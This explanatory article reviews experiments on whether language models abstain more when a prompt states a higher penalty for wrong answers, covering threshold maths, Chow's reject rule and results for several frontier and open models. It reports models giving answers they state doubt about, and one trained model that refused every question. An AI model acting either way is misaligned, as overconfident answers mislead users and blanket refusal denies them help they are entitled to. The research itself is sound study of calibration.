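# Whether language models abstain more as the stated penalty for wrong answers rises

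## The experiment and what a consistent answerer would do

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often state plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, as confidently as they state truths. A model can avoid some of these by abstaining, or declining to answer, when it is likely to be wrong. How sure it should be before answering depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than one in a pub quiz. To vary the stakes, experimenters tell a model in the prompt how many points it will lose for a wrong answer, then raise that penalty. A model that has stable estimates of its chances of being right, and uses them, should never answer more questions as the penalty rises. Published experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models behave this way.

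Most tests of language models deduct no points for wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5-mini scores higher, at −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2. The experimenters told neither model about a penalty, so this comparison does not test whether models change their behaviour in response to one.

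### One trial

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a typical version of the experiment in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. Standing instructions tell the model to act as a careful expert test-taker and explain the scoring: a correct answer earns 1 point, an incorrect answer loses λ points (the stated penalty), and the reply "ABSTAIN" earns 0. The model then receives a question, for instance from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. It either answers and gives a numerical confidence, or abstains. A second model extracts the decision, confidence and answer from the reply, and a third step checks the answer against the key. The tested model is never told whether it was right, so it cannot learn from one question how confident it should be before answering the next.

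The experimenters then repeat the exercise with different values of λ, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Wang and colleagues went as high as 100. For each value, the experimenters record the abstention rate, which is the share of questions the model declines to answer. Coverage is the share it answers.

Prompts differ in how much arithmetic they leave to the model. Wang and colleagues stated the penalty but not how sure the model should be before answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used a prompt that states the required probability, such as an instruction to abstain if the chance of being correct is below 75%, with an abstention counting as 75% correct. For someone who wants only the highest expected score, the two prompts can describe the same problem.

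### From penalty to threshold

Suppose an answerer has a candidate answer and gives it probability p of being correct. That probability is its credence. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is p − (1 − p)λ. Abstaining scores 0 for certain. The two options break even when

p − (1 − p)λ = 0, which gives p = λ/(1 + λ).

This break-even probability is the threshold, t. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above t. With a penalty of 3, one wrong answer cancels three correct ones, so t is 3/4.

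| Stated penalty (λ) | Threshold (t) | Chance of error at which answering breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

When λ = 0, the threshold is also 0. This is ordinary accuracy scoring, where any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The expected score of answering can be written as (1 + λ)(p − t), which shows how much a bad decision loses. Answering a question with confidence 0.7 when the penalty is 3 loses 4 × 0.05, or 0.2 points, on average. Answering the same question when the penalty is 99 loses 29 points on average. When p equals t, answering and abstaining have the same expected score, so an optimal answerer may do either. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) note this for the general problem in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*.

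An experimenter can get the same threshold without a penalty by rewarding abstentions. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Answering has expected score p, so it is better than abstaining when p exceeds t, as before. A reward of t for abstaining is equivalent to a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors, because shifting every score by the same amount, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option has the higher expected score. At t = 0.75, for example, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each gives 0.25, 0 and −0.75, and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the penalty scale with λ = 3.

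The halfway stage can also be used as a scoring rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this rule, under which a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and the expected score of answering is p − t. Scores from papers that use different scales need converting before they can be compared. For example, a loss of 3 points on the penalty scale at t = 0.75 is a loss of 0.75 on either of the others.

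### Where the rule and the proposal come from

The threshold rule is much older than language models. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters and can reject uncertain ones, leaving them for a rescan or a human inspector. Chow's rule, which dates from his 1957 paper, is to reject a pattern whenever the probability of its most likely identification is below a fixed threshold. No other rule gives fewer rejections for the same error rate.

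Chow worked with the largest tolerable chance of error, 1 − t in the notation used here, and derived it from three costs: (cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of an error − cost of being right). With costs of 0 for rejecting, −1 for being right and λ for an error, this equals 1/(1 + λ), so the required probability of being correct is again λ/(1 + λ). Chow also proved that the rejection rate never falls as the tolerance for error shrinks, which is the prediction that experiments on language models now test.

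In a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proposed stating the scoring rule in the prompts of mainstream language-model tests. They argued that models keep guessing partly because most influential benchmarks reward it, and suggested adding a line to each question that gives the threshold, the penalty and the zero score for "I don't know". There was a precedent in school exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, which took off marks for wrong answers and told candidates so. Kalai and colleagues credited Wu and colleagues with putting explicit penalties into prompts earlier that year, but emphasized doing so in tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench.

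They also wanted the penalty stated in the prompt instead of applied silently afterwards, because a hidden penalty makes the ranking of models depend on an unannounced number. A model that abstains often wins if the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains wins if it is low. When the prompt states the penalty, one model can be best at every setting by adjusting how often it abstains. The later version of the work, in *Nature*, calls a test an open rubric when the test-taker knows how errors and abstentions count. It also reports an experiment in which four frontier models mostly abstained more as the threshold rose.

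The preprint defines the penalty as t/(1 − t) but mistakenly lists it as 2 for t = 0.75, where the formula gives 3. The *Nature* version has 3, and *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same scoring rule, uses the equivalent of 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. If a prompt asked for 75% confidence but deducted 2 points for a wrong answer, a model that was, say, 70% confident would be told to abstain even though answering would have the higher expected score.

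### Ten questions

For example, an answerer might face ten questions, with credences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2 in its best answers. At t = 0.5 it declines the last three. At t = 0.75 it also declines the questions held at 0.7 and 0.6, and it declines more as t rises further. The expected scores below assume that the credences are accurate.

| λ | t | Questions declined | Expected score, following the threshold | Expected score, answering all ten |
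|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.68 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5 | 3.16 | −2.84 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 7 | 1.90 | −22.1 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 8 | 1.20 | −54.2 |

At λ = 99, the only question the answerer might still answer is the one where its confidence is 0.99. That is exactly the threshold, so the answerer can decline nine or ten questions, with an expected score of 0 either way.

The steady climb from 3 to 8 comes from the even spread of the credences, and other sets of questions give quite different curves. Suppose the answerer has credence 0.97 in five of its answers and 0.3 in the other five. It then declines five questions at each of the thresholds t = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. The line is flat because no credence lies between 0.5 and 0.95, and every decision is correct. If it has credence 0.8 in all ten answers, it declines none at 0.75 and all of them at 0.9. Chow gave a similar example, with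 two classes of pattern that overlap over part of their range. In the present notation, the best machine rejects nothing while t is below two-thirds, then rejects three-eighths of all patterns however strict the threshold becomes.

How steeply a model's abstention should rise with the penalty depends on its credences on the particular questions asked, so an experimenter needs some idea of those credences to know the correct slope.

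The choice of penalties also matters, because the threshold t rises quickly at first and then barely moves. Raising λ from 0 to 1 takes t from 0 to 0.5, but raising it from 10 to 100 takes t only from 0.91 to 0.99. The second increase should change the decision only on questions where the model's credence falls within that band, which is 0.08 wide. Yet on a graph with λ spaced evenly from 0 to 100, that range of λ takes up nine-tenths of the width. A flat line there is weak evidence that a model ignores the penalty, while a flat line between 0 and 10 is stronger evidence if the questions are hard enough for the model to hold many answers at middling credences.

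### Flat, erratic and blanket responses

Three patterns in the results differ from the rise shown in the table. In a flat response, the abstention rate stays about the same at every penalty. In an erratic response, the rate goes up and down as the penalty rises, or decisions on individual questions flip back and forth. In blanket refusal, the model abstains on nearly every question, including those it would get right. Training can cause blanket refusal. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that a model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on all of them.

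Only the erratic pattern conflicts with the rule on its face, and it can appear across the whole test or on a single question. Across the whole test, a response is monotone if the abstention rate never falls as the penalty or threshold rises. On a single question, an item-level reversal occurs when a model declines to answer at one threshold but answers at a stricter one. An answerer with fixed credences never does this, since a credence too low for a threshold of 0.5 is also too low for 0.75.

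The question-level check is stricter than the check on the abstention rate. If the rate falls, at least one question must have gone from declined to answered, but such reversals can also occur when the rate rises. For example, the answerer with ten questions might decline the usual three at t = 0.5. At 0.75 it might decline the five it holds with confidence 0.93, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and answer the three it declined before. The count would still rise from 3 to 5, as it should, but three questions would have reversed, and the expected score at λ = 3 would be −3.36 instead of 3.16.

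Real decisions are noisy, though, so reversals need careful interpretation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats abstention as a probability that depends on the stated threshold, the model's own confidence and the difficulty of the question. Each question then has an indifference point, the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and the shift from answering to abstaining around that point may be sharp or gradual. A model that declines a question 40% of the time at t = 0.5 and 60% of the time at t = 0.75 is responding in the right direction. But if the two decisions are independent, it will still decline at the lower threshold and answer at the higher one in 16% of paired trials (0.4 × 0.4).

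Moon also raises the possibility, when discussing the reversals found in open models, that the stated threshold changes the credence itself. A strict rule might lead a model to work longer on a problem and become surer of its answer, in which case answering would be reasonable. A reversal therefore rules out rule-following only if the model's credence stays the same when the threshold changes and its decisions don't involve chance.

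### Why passing the check is not enough

Moon calls a model "threshold-compliant" if it answers every question on which its credence is above t and declines the rest. Credences can't be observed directly, so Moon tests two implications of compliance: coverage never rises with t, and no question declined at one t is answered at a higher one. Barring noise and shifting beliefs, a model that fails either test is not following the rule, but passing both does not show that a model is following it. A model that always declines or always answers passes, because its decisions never change with t. So would a model that declined questions in alphabetical order, a few more at each step, or one that consistently used a cutoff 0.3 below t.

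Scores help to separate these cases. On the scale where abstaining earns t, a model's gain over always abstaining is the share of questions it answers multiplied by the difference between its accuracy on those questions and t. The gain is positive only if that accuracy exceeds the threshold t. Always abstaining therefore gains nothing, while answering all ten questions, where the expected accuracy is 0.679, produces a gain at t = 0.5 and a loss at t = 0.75 and above.

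A model can follow the threshold rule and still score poorly, because the rule uses the model's credences even if they are inaccurate. Suppose a model is 99% sure of every answer but right only half the time. At λ = 9, the rule has it answer every question, and it loses an average of 4 points per question. It never abstains at any penalty below 99, so over that range it behaves just like a model that always answers regardless of the penalty. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to measure the model's credences, for example by asking for its confidence, and compare them with its decisions to answer or abstain.

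## The case that models abstain more as the stakes rise

On the most favourable reading of the evidence, language models already abstain more as the penalty for wrong answers rises, but they may abstain too little or too much. On this view, a model has some information about which of its answers are less reliable, and it tends to withhold those first as the penalty increases. Developers would then need to adjust the size of an existing response, which should be easier than creating one.

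Most of the evidence for this case comes from two experiments published in 2026. In the first, frontier models, the most capable available at the time, answered factual questions in their own words under a stated scoring rule. In the second, models had to reply with a single digit, and each model's confidence was measured separately to test whether it predicted the decision to abstain.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

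In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. One question asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna, the nineteenth-century Mexican general, was vice president. Each model answered every question twice under each set of instructions, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies as correct, incorrect or no answer.

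In one condition the prompt contained only the question. In the others it also gave the scoring rule, with thresholds (t) of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The experimenters worded the rule as a reward for abstaining, so that at t = 0.75 an abstention earned 75% of the credit for a correct answer. At t = 0 they told the models to always make their best guess.

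Abstention rose with the threshold "in all cases but one". Four models at four thresholds give twelve steps from one threshold to the next, so if each step counts as a case, abstention rose in eleven of them. If the threshold had no effect, abstention would have fallen about as often as it rose. The four steps from t = 0 to t = 0.5 are weaker evidence, though, because the instructions change there from always guessing to abstaining when unsure. A model could abstain more at those steps without taking the size of the penalty into account.

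The published scores also give a rough idea of how often the models abstained. At a penalty of 1, a model's score is the share it got right minus the share it got wrong, so the share it declined is 1 minus twice the share right, plus the score. The first column of figures below comes from this formula. The second column uses the same formula, but with each model's accuracy when told always to guess as the share right. Assuming that permission to abstain does not produce extra right answers, that accuracy is the most a model could have got right, so the resulting abstention rate is a minimum. Rounding in the published scores could move these rates by a point or two.

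| Model | Abstention, question only | Minimum abstention at t = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1, question only | Score at λ = 1, with scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 4% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 18% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 4% | 24% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 22% | 7 | 14 |

*Scores are points per hundred questions.*

GPT-5 and Grok 4 clearly abstained more once the prompt included a penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions without a penalty and at least 22% with one, so its abstention rate may have risen or fallen. Its response to the prompt is clearer at t = 0, where it got 46% right instead of 37%, presumably because it stopped declining questions it had a fair chance of getting right. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions when the prompt gave no scoring rule, but only 1.5% when told to guess.

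The scores are better evidence than the abstention rates because they depend on which questions a model declines. All four models scored higher at λ = 1 when they were told the rule. Declining more questions at random would have pulled their scores towards zero, since all four were already positive. GPT-5's score rose by 13 points, which means its wrong answers fell by 13 per hundred questions more than its right answers did. For Grok 4 the difference was 20. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3 points, so the case is weaker for that model.

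Kalai and colleagues say this was not a controlled comparison between models. They ran each one at its default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table is a poor guide to which company's model handles penalties best. The paper also lists one model as GPT-5, while *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide that accompanies the released code, lists GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost, $2,778.56, so they almost certainly describe the same run, and one of the names is wrong.

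### What the negative scores imply

At penalties of λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four models scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, even though they were given the scoring rule. This means they were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered at λ = 3, and on fewer than 90% at λ = 9.

Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. A model that had accurate credences and followed the rule would be very unlikely to score below zero over thousands of questions, so each model has at least one of two faults. Its credences may be too high, treating a 60% chance as an 80% one, or its cutoff may be too low, so that it answers with a credence of 60% when the rule requires 75%. Only the first fault is overconfidence in the ordinary sense, and the scores cannot show which fault a model has.

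A model can respond strongly to the penalty and still score below zero, because breaking even allows so few wrong answers. When the prompt contained only the question, GPT-5 got about 49% right and 44% wrong. To break even without losing any right answers, it would have to cut its wrong answers to about 16% at λ = 3 and about 5% at λ = 9. Halving its wrong answers as the penalty rose from 0 to 3 would be a strong response, but its score would still be negative. A negative score therefore shows that a model abstained too little to break even, and the change in its abstention rate shows whether it responded to the penalty at all.

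Another part of the experiment suggests that the models could have abstained more using information they already had. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers the question twice, gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree, and abstains otherwise. With the scoring rule in the prompt, this check raised every model's score at a penalty of λ = 1. Gemini 3 Pro went from 46 to 55 points per hundred questions, GPT-5 from 18 to 30, Grok 4 from 22 to 26 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 14 to 17. The check also improved scores at penalties of 3 and 9.

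Gemini 3 Pro is the most striking case. With the check and no scoring rule in the prompt, it got 61% right and about 9% wrong, which would earn roughly 34 points per hundred questions at λ = 3. When the prompt included the rule and the model decided for itself whether to abstain, it scored below zero at that penalty. Disagreement between its answers was a usable warning of error, but the model did not fully use it when deciding whether to abstain. The check has the advantage of extra computation, since it needs two answers and a comparison instead of the usual single answer. Even so, the result supports the view that models can do much better at high penalties without knowing more facts.

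### Four models with an instructed threshold

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, looks more closely at how a model's decision to abstain depends on its confidence. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and three models with openly available weights: Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B. None of the models wrote out reasoning before deciding.

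In the first of the experiment's four phases, the models had to choose one of the four numbered options and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to the digit it chose. They then used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities so that, for example, answers with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. They used this calibrated confidence to estimate the model's credence before any threshold was introduced.

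In the fourth phase, the models were given the same questions with a confidence threshold, which ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The prompt instructed the model to choose an answer, silently rate the probability that it was correct, and output the answer's number if that probability was above the threshold. Otherwise the model was to output "5", meaning that it wished to consult an all-knowing model. The prompt mentioned no points or penalties, so the experiment tests whether models act on a threshold when they don't have to work it out themselves.

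Abstention increased with the threshold in all four models. GPT-4o's remaining answers became more accurate, by about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the threshold. This change is also in the right direction, but it is small for a rule that should guarantee high accuracy at high thresholds.

To measure how strongly each model responded to the threshold, Kumaran and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its decisions, which gives the probability of abstaining at any combination of threshold and confidence. The curve crosses 50% at a threshold called the indifference point, which equals the scale multiplied by the model's confidence, plus the shift. The scale is how far the indifference point rises with each extra point of confidence, and the shift is a constant bias towards answering (if positive) or abstaining (if negative). The policy temperature measures how gradually the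 model changes from answering to abstaining. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and a temperature close to 0.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | Indifference point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |

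The next table shows each model's expected abstention rate at different thresholds, calculated from these values, for questions on which the model's calibrated confidence is 80%.

| Threshold | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 37% | 53% | 68% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 12% | 22% | 36% | 52% | 69% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 16% | 24% | 34% | 46% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7% | 20% | 45% | 73% | 90% |
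| Following the rule exactly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Every model abstains more as the threshold rises, but the increase is too gradual. At low thresholds the models decline questions they should answer, and at 90% they answer some they should decline. GPT-4o errs most towards caution, and DeepSeek answers most readily at the highest threshold. Like the published indifference points, both tables leave out a term for question difficulty. For a question of average difficulty, that term would raise Gemma's indifference point to about 62% and DeepSeek's to about 96%, and would move the other two by only a few points. DeepSeek has the scale closest to 1, but it still leans towards answering on an average question.

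GPT-4o's abstentions are hard to justify at the lowest thresholds. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so the most likely option always has at least a 25% chance of being right. A model that followed the instruction would therefore never abstain at a threshold of 10% or 20%. But according to the fitted curve, when GPT-4o's confidence is 60%, it abstains about half the time at a 10% threshold.

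One possible explanation is that GPT-4o starts with a strong tendency to abstain, which a low threshold only partly overrides. In the second phase, the models were given no threshold but were told that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions in this phase, and its decisions implied a threshold of about 77%, compared with 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models differ because some implicitly treat an error as much worse than an unnecessary abstention. They leave open whether this comes from training on human feedback or from something else.

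### Whether confidence drives the decision

A model might abstain more at higher thresholds without comparing its confidence with the threshold. A 90% threshold sounds stricter than a 10% one, and that alone could make the model more reluctant to answer any question. In that case, its confidence from the first phase would not help predict which questions it declined.

Adding confidence to a statistical model that already included the threshold improved the fit for all four language models. For GPT-4o, it more than doubled a standard measure of fit, from 0.11 to 0.24. Confidence and the threshold had effects of about the same size, while the question's difficulty, its subject matter and how easily related text could be found on Wikipedia mattered much less. For Gemma, confidence raised the fit only from 0.34 to 0.37, so the shallower explanation may account for more of that model's behaviour.

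The threshold's apparent effect on abstention depended on when Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence. When they used confidence from the first phase, abstention by GPT-4o depended about equally on confidence and on the threshold. When they used the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the four options in the fourth phase, with the threshold already in the prompt, abstention seemed to depend almost entirely on confidence. They conclude that the later measurement already reflects the decision to abstain. This is plausible, because a model about to abstain puts more probability on the reply "5", which leaves less for the four answers. An experimenter who measured confidence only in the fourth phase could wrongly conclude that the threshold had no effect.

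A strict threshold might also make the model less sure of its answer, and the data cannot fully exclude this. GPT-4o's original choice was still its most probable option in 81.6% of the fourth-phase trials, so its ranking of the answers was fairly stable but changed in the rest.

Kumaran and colleagues tested more directly whether confidence causes abstention by intervening inside Gemma, using the second-phase prompt. They took the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a question, and found the average difference between those for questions it answered with high confidence and those for questions it answered with low confidence. When they added this difference to the activations on 500 new questions, Gemma abstained less than its usual 28%, and when they subtracted it, Gemma abstained more. They attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between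 the answers and the option to abstain, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. This supports the claim that confidence drives abstention, but the intervention may also have directly affected the choice to abstain, because the researchers sorted questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining.

### What the supporters concede

Gemma responded to the threshold only after Kumaran and colleagues changed the prompt. With the wording they used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third at higher thresholds. The effect of the threshold was not statistically significant. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold, and the researchers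 chose the one that made it abstain on every question.

That choice guaranteed a high abstention rate at the top of the range, so the overall rise in Gemma's row is partly due to how the researchers selected the prompt. It did not guarantee that the rate would climb steadily in between, or that Gemma would decline the questions on which it had been less confident. But with only the first prompt, they would have found that Gemma barely responded to the threshold. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase, so their finding that all four models respond to thresholds covers only models that already tended to abstain.

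The design also limits the conclusions because the models chose among four options and replied with a single digit, so they could not reason about the threshold or check an answer. Kumaran and colleagues present this as a way to isolate uncertainty about facts, and they leave open whether models that reason at length decide when to abstain in the same way. The frontier models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues did reason before answering, but that experiment did not measure their confidence. Neither experiment therefore shows a reasoning model comparing its own confidence with a threshold.

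Both papers also rely mainly on results across many questions, which can hide reversals on individual questions. The gradual curves in the second experiment do not by themselves show that such reversals were common. Apart from DeepSeek, the models always gave their most probable reply, so the same prompt should produce the same decision. The curves may be gradual largely because questions differ in ways that calibrated confidence fails to capture. The researchers also asked each model to state how likely its answer was to be correct. These stated estimates were worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they improved the prediction of which questions the model would decline, which supports this explanation. Neither measure captures everything that goes into the decision.

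Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model that adjusts well to a stated penalty might still misjudge the stakes when a user asks about a drug dose without saying how harmful an error would be. Tests without a stated penalty can measure how well a model judges the stakes for itself, but someone has to decide how bad each error is. Kalai and colleagues also accept that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstained is crude, since it has no category for an answer such as "I would guess 1837", which gives the user both information and a warning.

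### How a spelled-out threshold may help

To act on a stated penalty, a model has to convert it into a threshold, estimate its chance of being right and compare the two. The prompts in both experiments simplified this process. Kalai and colleagues rewarded abstention because that incentive is easier to understand. The reward equals the threshold, so the model has no conversion to do. Their example wording for a one-point penalty also tells the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. The prompt from Kumaran and colleagues went further by telling the model to choose an answer and rate its confidence before comparing that confidence with the threshold.

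Stating the threshold in the prompt may matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues gave models the penalty but left them to work out the threshold. Abstention on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, barely changed as the penalty rose from 0 to 100. Someone who thinks models do abstain more as the stakes rise can argue that these models failed to work out the threshold and would have abstained more if the prompt had included it. Kalai and colleagues have some evidence that the form of the rule matters less than this suggests, since performance was similar in a small test that used penalties instead of rewards. But the two sets of experiments also differ in their models, questions and range of penalties, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from the prompt.

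## The case that models keep answering whatever the penalty

On the opposing reading, language models can report doubt about an answer but do not act on that doubt when the penalty for errors rises. A model might estimate a 70% chance that its answer is right and still give it, even when the prompt deducts 100 points for a wrong answer. If models generally behave this way, developers cannot make them more cautious by describing the stakes, and users cannot assume that a model that answers is confident enough to justify the risk.

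### Ten models and penalties from 0 to 100

In their version of the experiment, called RiskEval, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. At each penalty they used 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 128 from GSM8K (a set of school-level arithmetic word problems) and all of GPQA Diamond. Many of the models were their makers' smaller and cheaper ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek-V3.2 was tested both with and without extended reasoning.

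The prompt gave the scoring rule, followed by an instruction to "provide your best answer in your own words" and state a numeric confidence. This instruction came immediately after the option to abstain, so it may have encouraged the model to answer. But it was the same at every penalty, so it cannot explain why a model with middling credences would not abstain more as the penalty rose.

Abstention on Humanity's Last Exam stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose, even though the models got most of the questions wrong and so had many answers they could have withheld. Their verbal confidence, meaning their stated probability of being correct, also stayed about level, which counts against the suggestion that a stricter rule makes models surer of their answers. Wang and colleagues regard the steady confidence as a good sign, because the scoring rule has no bearing on whether an answer is true,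 but they criticise the equally steady decisions about whether to answer.

### Comparing decisions with stated confidence

The researchers measured this mismatch with policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model makes the decision it should make if its stated confidence were its real credence. If a model answers a question with a stated confidence of 0.8, its decision is consistent at λ = 1, where the threshold for answering is 0.5, but inconsistent at λ = 10, where the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.909.

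Regret is the expected score lost by making the inconsistent decision. At λ = 10, answering with confidence 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, while abstaining scores 0, so the regret is 1.2 points. Dividing by 1 + λ = 11 gives a normalised regret of 0.109. This is the distance between the threshold and the stated confidence (0.909 − 0.8), so it doesn't grow merely because the penalty is large.

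On Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, policy consistency was high up to λ = 5 and dropped sharply from λ = 10. A model that never changed its behaviour would also produce this drop, which Wang and colleagues describe as a shift into unstable behaviour. The confidence threshold for answering rises from 0.833 at λ = 5 to 0.909 at λ = 10, and on Humanity's Last Exam five of the ten models have an average stated confidence between those two figures. If such a model keeps answering, many of its answers go from consistent to inconsistent at that step, so the drop is not evidence of erratic decisions.

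Normalised utility is the average score earned, again divided by 1 + λ. At λ = 10, a right answer adds 0.09 and a wrong one subtracts 0.91. At λ = 100, the figures are 0.01 and 0.99. The researchers compared each model's utility from its own decisions about when to answer with what it would have earned if a simple program had answered only when the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. The table shows results for three of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

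| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Utility, own decisions | Utility, stated confidence thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

GPT-4.1-mini's utility of −0.853 means that it abstained on at most 14% of the questions, because a wrong answer subtracts at most 0.99 and it must therefore have answered at least 86% wrongly. GPT-5-nano probably abstained more. The program would have declined nearly all of GPT-5-nano's answers, so the model could match the program's decisions almost only by abstaining, and it matched them on 19% of questions. The researchers' summary that models "almost never abstain" is therefore too strong for GPT-5-nano on this test, although a model that abstained on about a fifth of the questions whatever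 the penalty would still not be responding to the penalty.

The thresholded scores also help separate losses caused by overconfidence from losses caused by answering despite stated doubt. Any loss that remains after thresholding comes from wrong answers that the model gave with a stated confidence above the threshold. About 60% of the loss remains for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 20% for GPT-4.1-mini, and less than 1% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano is therefore a much better example than Gemini 2.5 Flash of a model that reports doubt and answers anyway.

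GPT-5-nano improved from −0.688 to −0.004, which is still slightly below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question. None of the ten models beat that always-abstain baseline on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, even with thresholding. The improvement shows that the models should have abstained far more, but not that their stated confidence can be used to choose which answers to keep.

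Results on GPQA Diamond provide some evidence that thresholding can do better than refusing every question. At penalties of 10 and above, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from −0.063 to 0.007 and GPT-5-mini's from −0.181 to 0.007. Refusing everything cannot produce a positive score, so the remaining answers must have been accurate enough to outweigh the penalties for wrong ones. Both scores are only slightly above zero, but even a perfect model could score no more than 0.09 at λ = 10 and 0.01 at λ = 100.

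### Telling the models to use their confidence

A model might fail to abstain because it is asked for its confidence but never told to use it when deciding whether to answer. Wang and colleagues tested this with a second prompt that added the instruction "Use your confidence to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN". In the same prompt, they told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough, to avoid the penalty.

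This barely changed the curves for abstention, regret and policy consistency, or average confidence. The researchers conclude that the models have a deep tendency to answer, which simple changes to the prompt cannot easily override.

The result makes it less likely that the models had simply misunderstood the task. But the second prompt still left them to work out how much confidence was enough, and it still asked for a best answer. The result also doesn't show that prompts in general can't get models to abstain. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, one of the models in RiskEval, on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. When told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, with no penalty for wrong answers, the model declined 71% of the questions.

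### Eleven models with an "I don't know" option

The prompting study in *Honesty over Accuracy* produced even flatter results on two of its three tests. In it, Mohamadi, Wang and Li tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2. They used penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, plus a control prompt that allowed "I don't know" but mentioned no points. The tests were GSM8K, MedQA (medical exam questions) and a 448-question version of GPQA.

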